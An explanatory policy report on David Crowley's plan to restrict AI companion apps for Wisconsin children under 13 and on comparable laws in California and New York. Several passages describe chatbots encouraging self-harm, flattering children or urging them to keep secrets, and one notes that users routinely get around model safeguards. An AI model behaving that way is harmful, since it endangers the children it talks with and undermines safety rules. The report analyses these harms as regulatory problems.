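# David Crowley's plan to limit AI chatbots for children and raise penalties for AI-generated sexual images of minors in Wisconsin

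## The plan, the campaign and the election result

On October 13, 2026, David Crowley, then the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, published an 11-point plan to regulate artificial intelligence and online platforms. Two of the points mention AI by name. One would restrict AI companion apps (chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant) for children under 13. The other would apply the same penalties to people who make or share AI-generated sexual images of children as to other child exploitation offenders. The remaining nine points cover social media, advertising and online fraud. Crowley won the election on November 3 and takes office on January 4, 2027, with Democratic majorities in both chambers of the Legislature. As of early December, no bill text for the plan has appeared.

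Crowley is 40, a former member of the state Assembly and the elected executive of Milwaukee County. He will be Wisconsin's first Black governor. CBS News' *Democrat David Crowley wins Wisconsin governor's race, defeating Trump ally Tom Tiffany* (2026) describes him as a "moderate Democrat", which fits his primary win. He dropped out of the primary, returned nine days later, and in August beat Francesca Hong, a state representative well to his left, by fewer than 4,000 votes.

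Crowley presented the plan at the Centers for Independence in Milwaukee with two supporters, according to *Crowley Calls for AI, Social Media Regulation* (Kilmer, 2026). Ross Winklbauer Sr., president of the Wisconsin Alliance for Retired Americans, talked about scammers who use AI to convince older people that they are speaking to a loved one. Danielle Scampini Linn, of the progressive group Motherhood for Good, said politicians had failed to protect children online and that children need to learn to use these tools safely. None of the plan's 11 points deals with teaching them. Asked how he would enforce the plan, Crowley said, "We pass the law," and added that the companies "need to be responding to us." The written plan gives somewhat more detail, proposing money for state enforcement agencies and a right for parents to sue.

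### The 11 points

The list below follows the order of the Crowley campaign's *David Crowley Announces Artificial Intelligence Policy Plan*. The points on chatbots and AI-generated sexual images are in bold.

1. Set children's accounts, and everyone's new accounts, to the highest privacy settings by default, which would cut off unsolicited messages from strangers. Adults could switch the settings off.
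2. Ban infinite scroll, autoplay and engagement-maximizing feeds on minors' accounts, along with push notifications to children overnight and during the school day.
3. Ban surveillance advertising, meaning ads that rely on harvested personal data.
4. Let parents sue platforms whose design choices or recommendations harm a child.
5. **Restrict AI companion apps for children under 13, require clear disclosures on any chatbot designed to form emotional bonds, and prohibit chatbots from posing as doctors, therapists or other licensed professionals.**
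6. **Raise penalties for online predators and for sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), and make the penalties for creating or sharing AI-generated sexual images of children equal to those for other child exploitation offenses.**
7. Penalize technology companies that knowingly profit from scam ads or let scammers use their services.
8. Require platforms to verify who an advertiser is before it can target Wisconsinites, and to find and remove fake accounts more aggressively.
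9. Require an easy tool for reporting scams, and a reply to every report within a set time.
10. Fund the state Department of Justice and DATCP, the Department of Agriculture, Trade and Consumer Protection, which handles consumer complaints, to fight online fraud and enforce antitrust law.
11. Invest in Adult Protective Services and in Aging and Disability Resource Centers, so that victims of fraud can get help.

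The plan is mostly about Meta, although the campaign billed it as an AI policy. Meta is the only company the campaign names in the 11 points, in a complaint about how much of its revenue comes from advertising. The campaign also gave more detail on addictive design, where it listed particular features and hours of the day, than on companion apps, where it gave only an age and a one-word action.

### What "restrict AI companion apps" covers

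News coverage made the chatbot proposal sound broader than it is. *David Crowley offers plan to regulate artificial intelligence in Wisconsin* (Carloni, 2026), written for the nonprofit newsroom Wisconsin Watch, has a subheading that describes Crowley as wanting to "limit AI chatbots for children under 13." The campaign's own wording was "Restrict AI companion apps for children under 13." Chatbots and companion apps are different products, or at least are marketed differently.

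An AI companion app is a chatbot designed to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with its user. The usual example is Character.AI, where people talk at length with invented characters. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is sold for many tasks. Read literally, Crowley's age limit applies only to companion apps and would let a ten-year-old use ChatGPT for help with fractions, while the subheading would restrict general-purpose chatbots too.

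People also use general-purpose chatbots for companionship. Mackie (2026) pointed out in *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* that a child can open one for homework and start treating it as a confidant within the same exchange. A definition based on what the product is for will therefore miss some of the use that worries parents, while one based on how the product behaves will catch a good deal more. Wisconsin legislators tried the behavioral approach in a bill that reached a hearing in February 2026. One of the humanlike qualities in that bill, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Wisconsin Bill Would Put Guardrails On Teen Use Of Humanlike AI Chatbots* (2026), was asking unprompted, emotional questions. Another was remembering past conversations, which many general-purpose chatbots do.

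Crowley's campaign did not choose between these approaches. Its single bullet point on chatbots describes what it would regulate in three ways. The age rule applies to "AI companion apps", the disclosure rule to chatbots designed to form emotional bonds, and the ban on posing as professionals simply to "chatbots". The first two might be the same thing, but whoever drafts the legislation would have to decide whether they are.

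The plan doesn't define "restrict" either. It could mean a flat ban for children under 13. The GUARD Act in Congress is a model for such a ban and would prohibit companions that simulate relationships with minors, according to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026). "Restrict" could equally mean that a child may use the app if a parent agrees or if the company builds in certain safeguards, which was the approach of the February bill. The GUARD Act and the February bill both cover everyone under 18. Crowley's age limit is much lower, so his plan would leave teenagers aged 13 to 17 with only the disclosure rule and the ban on fake therapists.

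### A campaign about data centers

Very little of the governor's race was about the issues in Crowley's plan. Carloni said the race had focused more on data center construction than on AI technology. Data centers are the warehouses of servers that AI companies need, and Wisconsin has attracted some very large ones, including a Microsoft project of more than $7 billion in Mount Pleasant. By July 2026, 76% of respondents to the Marquette Law School poll said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, up from 55% the previous October, according to FOX6 News' *Wisconsin governor race* (2026). Only 5% of voters in the July poll called data centers their most important issue, according to NOTUS's *Data Centers Are Defining the Wisconsin Governor's Race*, but ads that mentioned them made up about a tenth of broadcast spending before the primaries. Two groups supporting Crowley paid for most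 of those ads.

The issue was awkward for Crowley. His Republican opponent, U.S. Representative Tom Tiffany, opened the general election campaign by posting a clip in which Crowley spoke of Wisconsin's chance to become "an AI and a data hub" for the country and the globe. Crowley's spokesman said the Tiffany campaign had taken its clips out of context. But Crowley had also refused to back Hong's moratorium on data center construction, and one Hong supporter who later came to support him told the Madison newspaper Isthmus that Crowley had "evolved on data centers." By the fall, he held that communities could refuse data centers and that companies building them must use union labor and pay for their own energy and infrastructure.

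Crowley and Tiffany both wanted guardrails on data centers, but they disagreed on details, most clearly on the state sales tax exemption for building and equipping them. Tiffany promised to end the exemption. Crowley wanted a review and tougher conditions, including 100% clean power, according to UpNorthNews' *Data center double-talk*. Crowley's October plan contains nothing about data centers.

Crowley had wanted to hold companies responsible for some time before the plan came out. In the spring he complained that Republican leaders had ended the legislative session without taking up oversight of AI or data centers, according to Civic Media (2026). In an August interview with the Wisconsin Alliance for Retired Americans, whose president later stood beside him in Milwaukee, he said that "we have to have some teeth" and that, to his knowledge, Wisconsin had passed nothing to hold companies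 like X or Meta accountable for what people post on their platforms. He also wanted to work with the attorney general's office to avoid unintended consequences from a new law. UpNorthNews' *David Crowley wants to stop Big Tech companies from scamming Wisconsinites* (2026) put the conversation in the context of online scams, which cost people in the state an estimated $1.2 billion a year. Chatbots do not come up in it. That probably explains why the October plan is a policy on scams and social media to which the campaign added two points on AI.

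### Tiffany's reply

In a statement that Kilmer quoted, Tiffany did not attack the plan and said he would support "common-sense guardrails that protect children and seniors." His examples were age verification for app providers, stronger parental consent, more parental control over what children do online, and keeping sensitive data away from foreign adversaries such as China.

The two candidates agreed that the state needed rules to protect children, but they differed over who should be responsible. Crowley's campaign wanted to put the burden on technology companies, "not parents," and back it up with lawsuits, while Tiffany's list relied on parents and gave them more controls. A rule for children under 13 requires some form of age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a birth date to checking a document. Tiffany said outright that he would require age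 verification. Crowley did not mention it in his 11 points, although the age limit on companion apps cannot work without some form of age assurance.

### Checking the charges against Tiffany

Crowley's campaign closed its announcement with three accusations about Tiffany's record in Congress. All three start from something real.

The campaign wrote that Tiffany "cast the deciding vote" on a bill to stop states from regulating AI. The bill was H.R. 1, the large tax and spending package that Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The version that the House passed in May 2025 included a 10-year ban on state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems, as quoted by PolitiFact. It passed 215 to 214, with one member voting present. The tally in House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025) shows that all 215 yes votes came from Republicans. Tiffany was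 one of them. The bill would have failed if any of the 215 had voted no, so his vote was decisive, but no more so than the other 214.

The campaign left out that the ban never became law. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it, and the House then passed the final law without it, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Crowley announced his plan more than 15 months after the Senate vote. It is still fair to hold the earlier vote against a candidate for governor, since a 10-year ban would very likely have blocked a Wisconsin rule on companion apps. The ban would have had less effect on Crowley's other AI proposal. The House had added an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and that exemption would presumably have covered tougher sentences for AI-generated sexual images of children.

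Crowley's campaign also accused Tiffany of skipping a House vote to protect children from harmful chatbots. The vote was on the KIDS Act, a package of online safety rules for minors. *Congressman Tom Tiffany's AI Deep Fake Campaign* (2026), by the progressive group Better Wisconsin Together, had identified the vote in August. The House passed the act by 267 to 117 on June 29, 2026, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists Tiffany among 47 members who did not vote.

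The same pages of the Record make the charge look weaker, because they show that Tiffany also missed the next vote that evening, on terrorism insurance. His absence is therefore little evidence of his view of chatbots, and it fits a habit of missing votes. Earlier in the year he missed all three House votes on a major housing law, which his spokesperson attributed to scheduling conflicts, according to UpNorthNews' *Tiffany campaigns on housing* (2026). His absence also did not affect the outcome. The House took up the bill under a procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, and supporters had 11 votes more than the 256 they needed.

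More awkwardly for Crowley, both of Wisconsin's Democrats in the House, Gwen Moore and Mark Pocan, voted no, while the state's other five Republicans voted yes. Crowley might sympathize with some Democrats' objection that the KIDS Act could limit states' power to enforce stronger protections for children. A bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general had warned of this, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said it weighed heavily in her decision to oppose the bill, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. It is unclear whether Moore and Pocan had the same worry. The bill's requirements for chatbots were modest. Companies would have to tell minors that the chatbot is an AI system and give them crisis hotline information, according to the summary in Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 588* (2026), but the bill sets no age limit on companion apps.

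The campaign wrote that Tiffany "previously passed $68 billion in tax cuts" for technology companies. The figure almost certainly comes from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026). It put the 2025 federal income tax breaks at $18.7 billion for Microsoft, $18.4 billion for Alphabet, $17.4 billion for Amazon and $13.7 billion for Meta, which add up to $68.2 billion.

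The number is sound, but it measures something other than what the campaign claimed. ITEP defines a tax break as the difference between what a company paid and what it would owe at the full 21% corporate rate. Many provisions contribute to that difference, and some are older than either of Trump's tax laws, as Wamhoff and Gardner acknowledged about an overlapping set of companies in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*. According to Groz (2026), companies saved by claiming research credits, paying employees in stock options, and selling products abroad that are based on their intellectual property. They also used bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year it buys it, instead of over the equipment's life as under ordinary rules.

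Tiffany's vote matters most for bonus depreciation, which was due to phase out until the 2025 law expanded it and made it permanent. Tiffany supported that law. The tax break was worth close to $12 billion to Microsoft and $6.5 billion to Amazon that year. The charge would be fair if it said he voted for a package that enlarged or preserved a good part of $68 billion in tax breaks. Nobody has published a figure for how much of that total would have disappeared without the law.

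### The result and the new Legislature

Crowley won by about 54% to 45%. He led by roughly 217,000 votes in the unofficial count that Isthmus reported. The outgoing governor, Tony Evers, had won by about 90,000 votes in 2022. The last Marquette poll, released on October 28, had shown a much closer race, 47% to 44%, with 9% undecided.

The result is weak evidence of how voters feel about chatbots. Democrats did well across the country that night, President Trump's approval was at 30% in one October poll, and voters repeatedly told reporters that their main concern was the economy. But the election improved the plan's chances of passing, because Democrats flipped the Senate and the Assembly and will hold both together with the governorship for the first time in 16 years.

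The Democratic majorities are narrow, at 53 to 46 in the Assembly and 18 to 15 in the Senate. If every Republican opposed a bill, it would fail if more than three Democrats in the Assembly or more than one in the Senate joined them. Republicans may not all oppose a bill on this subject, though. Representative Lindee Brill, a Republican, argued for the February chatbot bill at its hearing.

Legislative Democrats chose their leaders on November 10. Greta Neubauer of Racine will be Assembly speaker, Dianne Hesselbein of Middleton will be Senate majority leader, and Mark Spreitzer of Beloit will be Senate president. Before the election, Neubauer, Hesselbein and their colleagues had named school funding, housing, child care, health care, campaign finance, voting rules, abortion and the bargaining rights of public employees as priorities. Isthmus, which compiled the list, added that new restrictions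 on data centers might come up. The list does not include AI rules for children.

Crowley's remarks since the election have been similar. Two days after the vote, van Wagtendonk (2026), in *Governor-Elect Crowley Eyes Bold Agenda, Warns Against Overreach*, asked him what his first and most important tasks were. He named his transition team, the budget and the cost of living, including housing, child care, health care, utilities and property taxes. Kertscher (2026), in *What David Crowley promised in his early remarks as governor-elect*, listed similar promises: lower costs, property tax relief, and wider access to health care and child care.

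Spreitzer came closest to echoing the October plan. FOX6 News' *Wisconsin Democrats prepare to control Capitol for first time in 16 years* reported that, on the day of the leadership votes, he listed "tackling AI and data center regulation" among Senate Democrats' priorities, along with local government funding and the cost of health care. He did not mention children or chatbots, and AI politics in Wisconsin has mostly concerned data centers, so it is unclear what AI regulation he meant. Crowley met both new majorities behind closed doors that day. When FOX6 asked him afterwards what the Legislature should take up first, he dodged the question.

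## How a limit on companion apps for children under 13 would work

A bill to enact Crowley's age limit would have to define companion apps and specify what companies must do about children who use them and how companies should know that a user is a child. Wisconsin legislators addressed these questions in a bill that failed in March 2026. California and New York have since enacted laws that Wisconsin drafters could borrow from.

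### Which products count

A law could define a companion app by its purpose or by its features. Crowley's wording suggests purpose, at least for the disclosure rule, which covers chatbots designed to form emotional bonds. New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, also starts with purpose. It applies to systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user," according to The Indian Express's *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*.

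A definition by purpose is easy to apply to Character.AI, and it leaves homework helpers alone. But it lets a company's marketing settle much of the question, and it misses the best-known case. California named its new chatbot law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so a law limited to products built for companionship would probably not have applied to it. (Raine was 16, so Crowley's age limit would not have covered him either.)

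Wisconsin's February bill, Assembly Bill 965, defined companion chatbots by their features. The official summary of the matching Senate bill, reproduced in BillTrack50's *WI SB939* (2026), defines a companion chatbot as one that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering past conversations and preferences to personalize the exchange, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The summary joins these with "and," so a chatbot would have to do all three to meet the definition.

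Because of that "and", the definition covered only chatbots with every listed feature, so any company could have escaped it by removing one. Many general-purpose chatbots have a memory and will discuss a breakup for as long as the user likes, but whether they also ask unprompted emotional questions depends on how the company has tuned them lately. ChatGPT might have been inside the definition or outside it. A romantic role-play app that never raised the user's feelings first would have been exempt, which can't be what the sponsors wanted.

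The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, also uses features to define companion apps in its model bill, which explicitly aims to exclude general-purpose chatbots. The center's *SAFE CHAT Act Summary* (2025) lists humanlike traits, features that encourage engagement, and unprompted contact with the user. ChatGPT and Gemini have at least some of these, so the list probably separates companion apps from general-purpose chatbots less cleanly than the center intends.

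California's law defines companion chatbots by what they can do. They give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). ChatGPT almost certainly meets this definition, but OpenAI still publicly backed the law.

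New York's legislators mostly stopped trying to distinguish companion chatbots from others. Their new law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs," which describes practically every modern chatbot. The law lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors, including claims to have emotions, flattery, and encouragement to keep secrets. The consumer group Public Citizen's model law similarly applies to any chatbot, and restricts simulated feelings, simulated relationships and nudges to come back for companionship.

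This approach suits the way children use chatbots, since the rules still apply when a conversation about fractions turns into one about loneliness. But the New York law does not define flattery, so it is unclear whether a chatbot that tells a child "great question" is breaking it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, asked in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. In comments on a Washington State bill, Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) called for testable requirements based on concrete product features. New York's ban on using a minor's health or personal information acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session would meet that standard, because an engineer can check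 compliance in a way that nobody can with flattery.

### The February 2026 bill

Thirteen Assembly Republicans introduced AB 965 on January 29, 2026, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 965* (2026). The Senate version followed on February 6. BillTrack50 lists 16 sponsors for the Senate version, and the only Democrat is Mark Spreitzer, the incoming Senate president. Spreitzer was already a sponsor when he named AI regulation as a priority after the election.

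The bill stopped short of banning companion chatbots for minors. A company could offer one to a Wisconsin child if it had built in safety measures, so that the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering the child mental health services, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or a suitable adult
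- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law, including by creating CSAM, or child sexual abuse material
- describing or depicting sexually explicit conduct, or soliciting it from the child
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or desires ahead of facts or the child's safety
- optimizing engagement in a way that overrides the other safeguards

"Not foreseeably capable" is a very hard standard to meet. A language model's replies vary from one conversation to the next, and users regularly get around models' safeguards. A company can make harmful replies rare, but it would struggle to show that nobody could have foreseen one, so the bill, read strictly, came close to a ban.

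The wording seems to come from California. GovTech's *Child-Safety Chatbot Bill Clears Senate* quotes a definition from that state's AB 1064 that opens with the same words as Wisconsin's, and the summary in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) contains the same test of what a chatbot is "foreseeably capable" of doing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in the fall of 2025 because he was concerned that it could amount to a ban on minors using these tools. The law he signed in September 2026 instead requires "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful conduct, a standard that a company can meet. A Wisconsin drafter who starts from AB 965 could improve it by making the same change.

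Until January 1, 2027, the Wisconsin prohibition would have applied only if a company knew that a user was a child. After that date, it would have protected any user under 18 unless the company had reasonably determined that the user was an adult, so in practice companies would have had to check users' ages.

DATCP, or the state Department of Justice in consultation with it, could have sought up to $25,000 per violation. A child who suffered actual harm, or the child's parent, could also have sued for actual and punitive damages and attorney fees without waiting for the state to act. The State of Wisconsin's lobbying register, *Legislative Efforts*, shows that the Wisconsin Civil Justice Council opposed the bill because of this right to sue, known as a private right of action. The trade group TechNet also registered against the bill. Meta reported a lobbying communication on the day of the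 hearing but listed its position as "other."

The hearing took place on February 4. Representative Brill said legislators did not want to do a parent's job and were trying to give parents tools. Critics replied that the age checks would be so burdensome that some companies would leave Wisconsin, and that young people would end up handing over more sensitive data, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. A coalition letter also raised First Amendment concerns.

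The next day, Representatives Franklin and Joers offered an amendment. The Legislature's history of the bill records no committee vote after that, and the bill failed on March 23 along with other unfinished business. PolicyRisk's *WI SB939* lists the Senate version as failed too. The bill failed even though Republicans had written it and controlled both chambers. Lawmakers who want to revive it will have to reintroduce it in the new Legislature.

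### A 12-year-old with three chatbots

Other states have also drawn the line at 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, although the Indian Express headline calls it a proposed law. California's law, SB 1119, defines a child as anyone under 18, at least in the August 2026 text on GovBuddy's *SB 1119*. A few of its provisions use 16 as the cutoff, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027.

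The GUARD Act is still a bill. It had cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously by June 2026. Accounts of its scope differ. Tulfo and Liu described it as a ban on companions that simulate relationships with minors, while Wisconsin Public Radio called it an age verification bill for chatbots. Mackie described a ban on minors using AI chatbots, with narrow exceptions for single-subject educational tools. Andy Jun, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, told Mackie that the bill's definitions are broad enough to cover ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

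Suppose a 12-year-old in Wausau uses a dedicated companion app, a general-purpose chatbot, and a math tutor that remembers which problems she got stuck on. The table shows which of these products each definition would cover if it applied in Wisconsin.

| Definition | Protects | Companion app | General-purpose chatbot | Math tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley's plan, read as a test of purpose | Under 13 | Yes | No | No |
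| Wisconsin's AB 965 | Under 18 | Yes, if it asks emotional questions unprompted | Possibly | Only if it also asks about feelings and discusses personal matters |
| California's SB 1119 | Under 18 | Yes | Almost certainly | Only if it can also meet social needs |
| New York's S. 9051-B | Under 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it fits an exemption and cannot leave its subject |
| GUARD Act | Under 18 | Yes | Yes, on Jun's reading | No, if it teaches one subject |

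The effect of coverage differs in each row. The GUARD Act would bar the girl from using a covered chatbot, while the New York law would let her keep using it without some of its features.

At the Wisconsin hearing, Kouri Marshall of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, told legislators that AB 965 could apply to a math tutor that remembers a student's struggles and offers encouragement. Going by the bill's summary, Marshall was mostly wrong, because the bill requires three features and the tutor he described has only one of them, memory. The bill could apply to a tutor that opened every session by asking a student how she was feeling and then chatted with her about her friends, but that tutor would effectively be a companion.

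The industry's objection is stronger against other definitions. The trade group NetChoice argued that a definition based on retained information and personalized interactions would classify an office application that learns a worker's preferences as an "AI companion." Chamber of Progress' *Oppose HB 952* (2026) made a similar argument about educational tools in Maryland. In New York, The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned that an earlier version of the bill would cover educational and research tools.

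The New York law as enacted does create problems for the tutor. A program that calls itself the girl's teacher may be claiming a "professional relationship" or the role of an authority figure, and its praise may count as flattery. It could probably remember from one session to the next that she finds fractions hard, but it could not remember that she panics during tests, because that is information about her well-being. A human tutor would want to know about the panic.

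Other states' exemptions help customer service bots more than math tutoring bots. New York exempts customer service, internal business systems, and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but does not mention education. California's definition leaves out customer service, research, technical assistance and video games, and the law also exempts the operators of certain educational chatbots. But a California Assembly committee analysis described the educational exemption as applying to postsecondary institutions, so it would do little for bots that tutor children under 13.

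The GUARD Act's exception for single-subject tools is the closest fit, and Wisconsin could copy it. New York's lawmakers limited some of their exemptions to chatbots that cannot respond on topics outside their purpose. Applied literally to a tutor, that condition would stop the tutor from responding when a child types that she wants to hurt herself. A Wisconsin exemption should therefore allow a tutor to go off topic to direct a child to help.

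### What "restrict" could mean

The simplest restriction is a ban. Missouri's *HB 1742*, as introduced, would have made it unlawful to let a minor use a companion chatbot for "recreational, relational, or companion purposes," according to the Missouri House of Representatives' summary. It would also have required proof of age and kept companion chatbots off any device that a minor regularly uses. A ban is easy to explain to voters and judges, though its simplicity could help or hurt it in court.

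A ban on its own would give the least protection to children determined to get past it. A 12-year-old who enters a false birth date gets the adult version of the product. Mackie pointed out that the GUARD Act restricts who may use a chatbot but does not require the chatbot to do anything specific when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

Crowley could instead leave the decision to parents. The federal CHATBOT Act, sponsored by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require companies to build "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). Parents could set time limits, adjust privacy settings, and turn off rewards and push notifications (Ambrose, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026).

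California's law also gives parents the controls, but its default settings are strict. A child's chatbot must have long-term memory and push notifications turned off, with some leeway on memory from age 16. It must also stop after an hour of continuous use or two hours in a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change the settings, and the parent of a child under 16 can shut off access completely. Most parents probably never open the settings page, and the defaults protect their children too. Maria Raine, Adam's mother, said many parents had not understood the dangers.

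A rule that relied on consent alone would be closer to Tiffany's proposals than to Crowley's.

The remaining option is to let children use the product without the companionship features, as New York's law does. Removing simulated feelings and flattery leaves a general-purpose chatbot still good for homework but leaves a companion app with very little to offer. The law therefore works much like a ban for companion apps and like a filter for other products, which may be what many supporters of Crowley's plan want.

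New York's law also addresses children who lie about their age. A company may provide the barred features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Anyone who skips the age check gets a version without those features. California similarly lets companies either determine users' ages or apply the child protections to everyone.

### Why the line is at 13

The age cutoff of 13 comes from privacy law. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires companies to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children, and to other services when they actually know a user is under 13. Many companies with a general audience avoid the consent requirement by setting a minimum age of 13 in their terms of use. Congress chose the age for rules on data collection,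 without deciding at what age a child can cope with a simulated friend.

Chatbot companies have since set different age limits. OpenAI's teen version of ChatGPT is for users aged 13 to 17. In 2025, Google announced that it would open Gemini to children under 13 through Family Link, its system of parent-managed accounts. The Tech Justice Law Project criticized the move and noted that Google was in court that same week as a defendant in a case about chatbot harms. Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to anyone under 18.

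Crowley's limit would not change Character.AI's stated age rule, which is already stricter. It would matter more for smaller apps and for enforcement. A 12-year-old who signs up for an app with a minimum age of 13 is currently breaking the company's terms, but under a state limit the company could be breaking the law.

How much else the limit would add to COPPA depends on what "restrict" means. Under COPPA, a parent can consent to the data collection, and the child can then use the product. A state ban on companion apps would remove that choice. A state rule requiring parental consent would largely repeat COPPA, because a companion app that remembers its user collects personal information. The state could still go further by covering companies that avoid learning their users' ages, if federal law allows it.

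### How a company would find out who is 12

The cheapest form of age assurance is self-declaration, in which the user types in a birth date. It reveals little about the user, but a child can easily get past it by entering an earlier date. New York's law lets a company rely on self-declaration only when the user says they are a minor.

Age estimation software guesses a user's age from their face or behavior. For a face-based estimate, the user takes a selfie or a short video. New York's attorney general included this method in proposed rules for social media, according to WAMC's *TikTok, Instagram may request selfie to verify age under proposed NY rules* (2025). Hughes reported in *New York to restrict 'addictive' social media features for children* (2026) that the state released its new rules in July 2026. The chatbot law's age checks come from the same framework.

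Software that estimates age from faces is unreliable around age 13. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, published tests of six such systems. The average error on a large set of visa photos was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 a decade earlier. That average covers people of all ages, and the software has probably improved since, but even half that error would be enough to confuse a sixth grader with an eighth grader. A company enforcing a limit of 18 can allow for errors by asking anyone who looks under 25 for more proof. With a similar margin, a company enforcing a limit of 13 would have to ask most high school students for more proof.

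OpenAI also estimates users' ages. It automatically moves users to ChatGPT for Teens if its system judges that they are under 18 or if they give an age from 13 to 17, according to a company statement in Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. The federal figures on faces don't measure how often that system is wrong. OpenAI uses it to separate teenagers from adults, while Crowley's limit would require a company to separate 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds.

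Document checks are the most reliable way to verify an adult's age. But 13-year-olds do not have driver's licenses, so verifying their age this way means relying on a passport, a birth certificate or a parent's word. The checks also put everyone's privacy at risk, because a company cannot identify children without checking adults too. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside vendor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the vendor had handled in age-related appeals.

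New York's lawmakers tried to limit the loss of privacy from age checks. Companies must delete the information immediately after the check unless they have another legal duty to keep it. They must also offer more than one method, including at least one that either does not rely on government ID or lets the user stay anonymous to the company.

Checking age through the device may be a better way to enforce a limit at 13. From January 1, 2027, California will require makers of operating systems to ask for age information when someone sets up an account, and to pass an age bracket to any app store or developer that requests it. The youngest bracket is under 13, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026). Wisconsin could require companion apps to request the bracket and act on it, using a system that the companies have to build for California anyway.

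The signal is only as accurate as the information someone enters at setup. It should work fairly well on a phone that a parent sets up for an 11-year-old, and badly on a hand-me-down tablet still logged in to the parent's account. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, opposes age checks for all users but supports a similar system, an opt-in "child flag" that parents switch on once per device. Tiffany's call for age verification by app providers suggests that some Republicans might accept a device signal too.

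### The dispute over loopholes

Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026, and companies have tried to shape many of them. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* gives the clearest account of how they do it. In March, it compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favored companies.

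Five of the six bills exempted chatbots inside another service, which could let companies such as Meta and Google avoid the rules for some popular products. The bills also limited lawsuits, in some cases by leaving enforcement entirely to the state attorney general, and narrowed when a company has to treat a user as a child. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty," and Arizona's extra protections covered only account holders who were minors. Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, called these provisions a "technical loophole," since a company could strongly suspect that a user was a child and still do nothing.

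Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii, but Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role in the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill but said Google had been consistent about what it wanted. Bagchi also objected to Hawaii's knowledge standard, but for the opposite reason to advocates. Chamber of Progress feared the standard would push companies to verify ages or collect too much data on how people behave.

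In June the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, accused technology companies of having "killed or gutted chatbot safety bills in state after state." In September, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, that companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products. Google's proposals for federal law, *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, call for disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and a protocol for questions about self-harm.

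A bill can have company support without being weak. OpenAI backed California's SB 1119, which requires independent audits, allows some private lawsuits, and carries penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child for intentional violations. Tech:NYC, an industry group, criticized the "vague language" of New York's law and said that safety should not mean cutting children off from tools that help them learn, according to AFP's *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). The complaint about vagueness is fair.

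The exemption for chatbots inside other services matters most for Wisconsin. Crowley's campaign singled out Meta, which puts its AI assistant and AI characters inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A bill with that exemption could restrict a small companion app that few Wisconsin children have heard of but not the chatbot inside an app that many of them already use.

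## What is known about children and companion chatbots

Most American children aged 9 and over have tried a chatbot. Far fewer seem to have used a companion app, and researchers know very little about how these apps affect children under 13, the only group Crowley's age limit would cover. Most of the evidence on harm comes from teenagers, and much of it concerns general-purpose chatbots.

### How many children use chatbots, and for what

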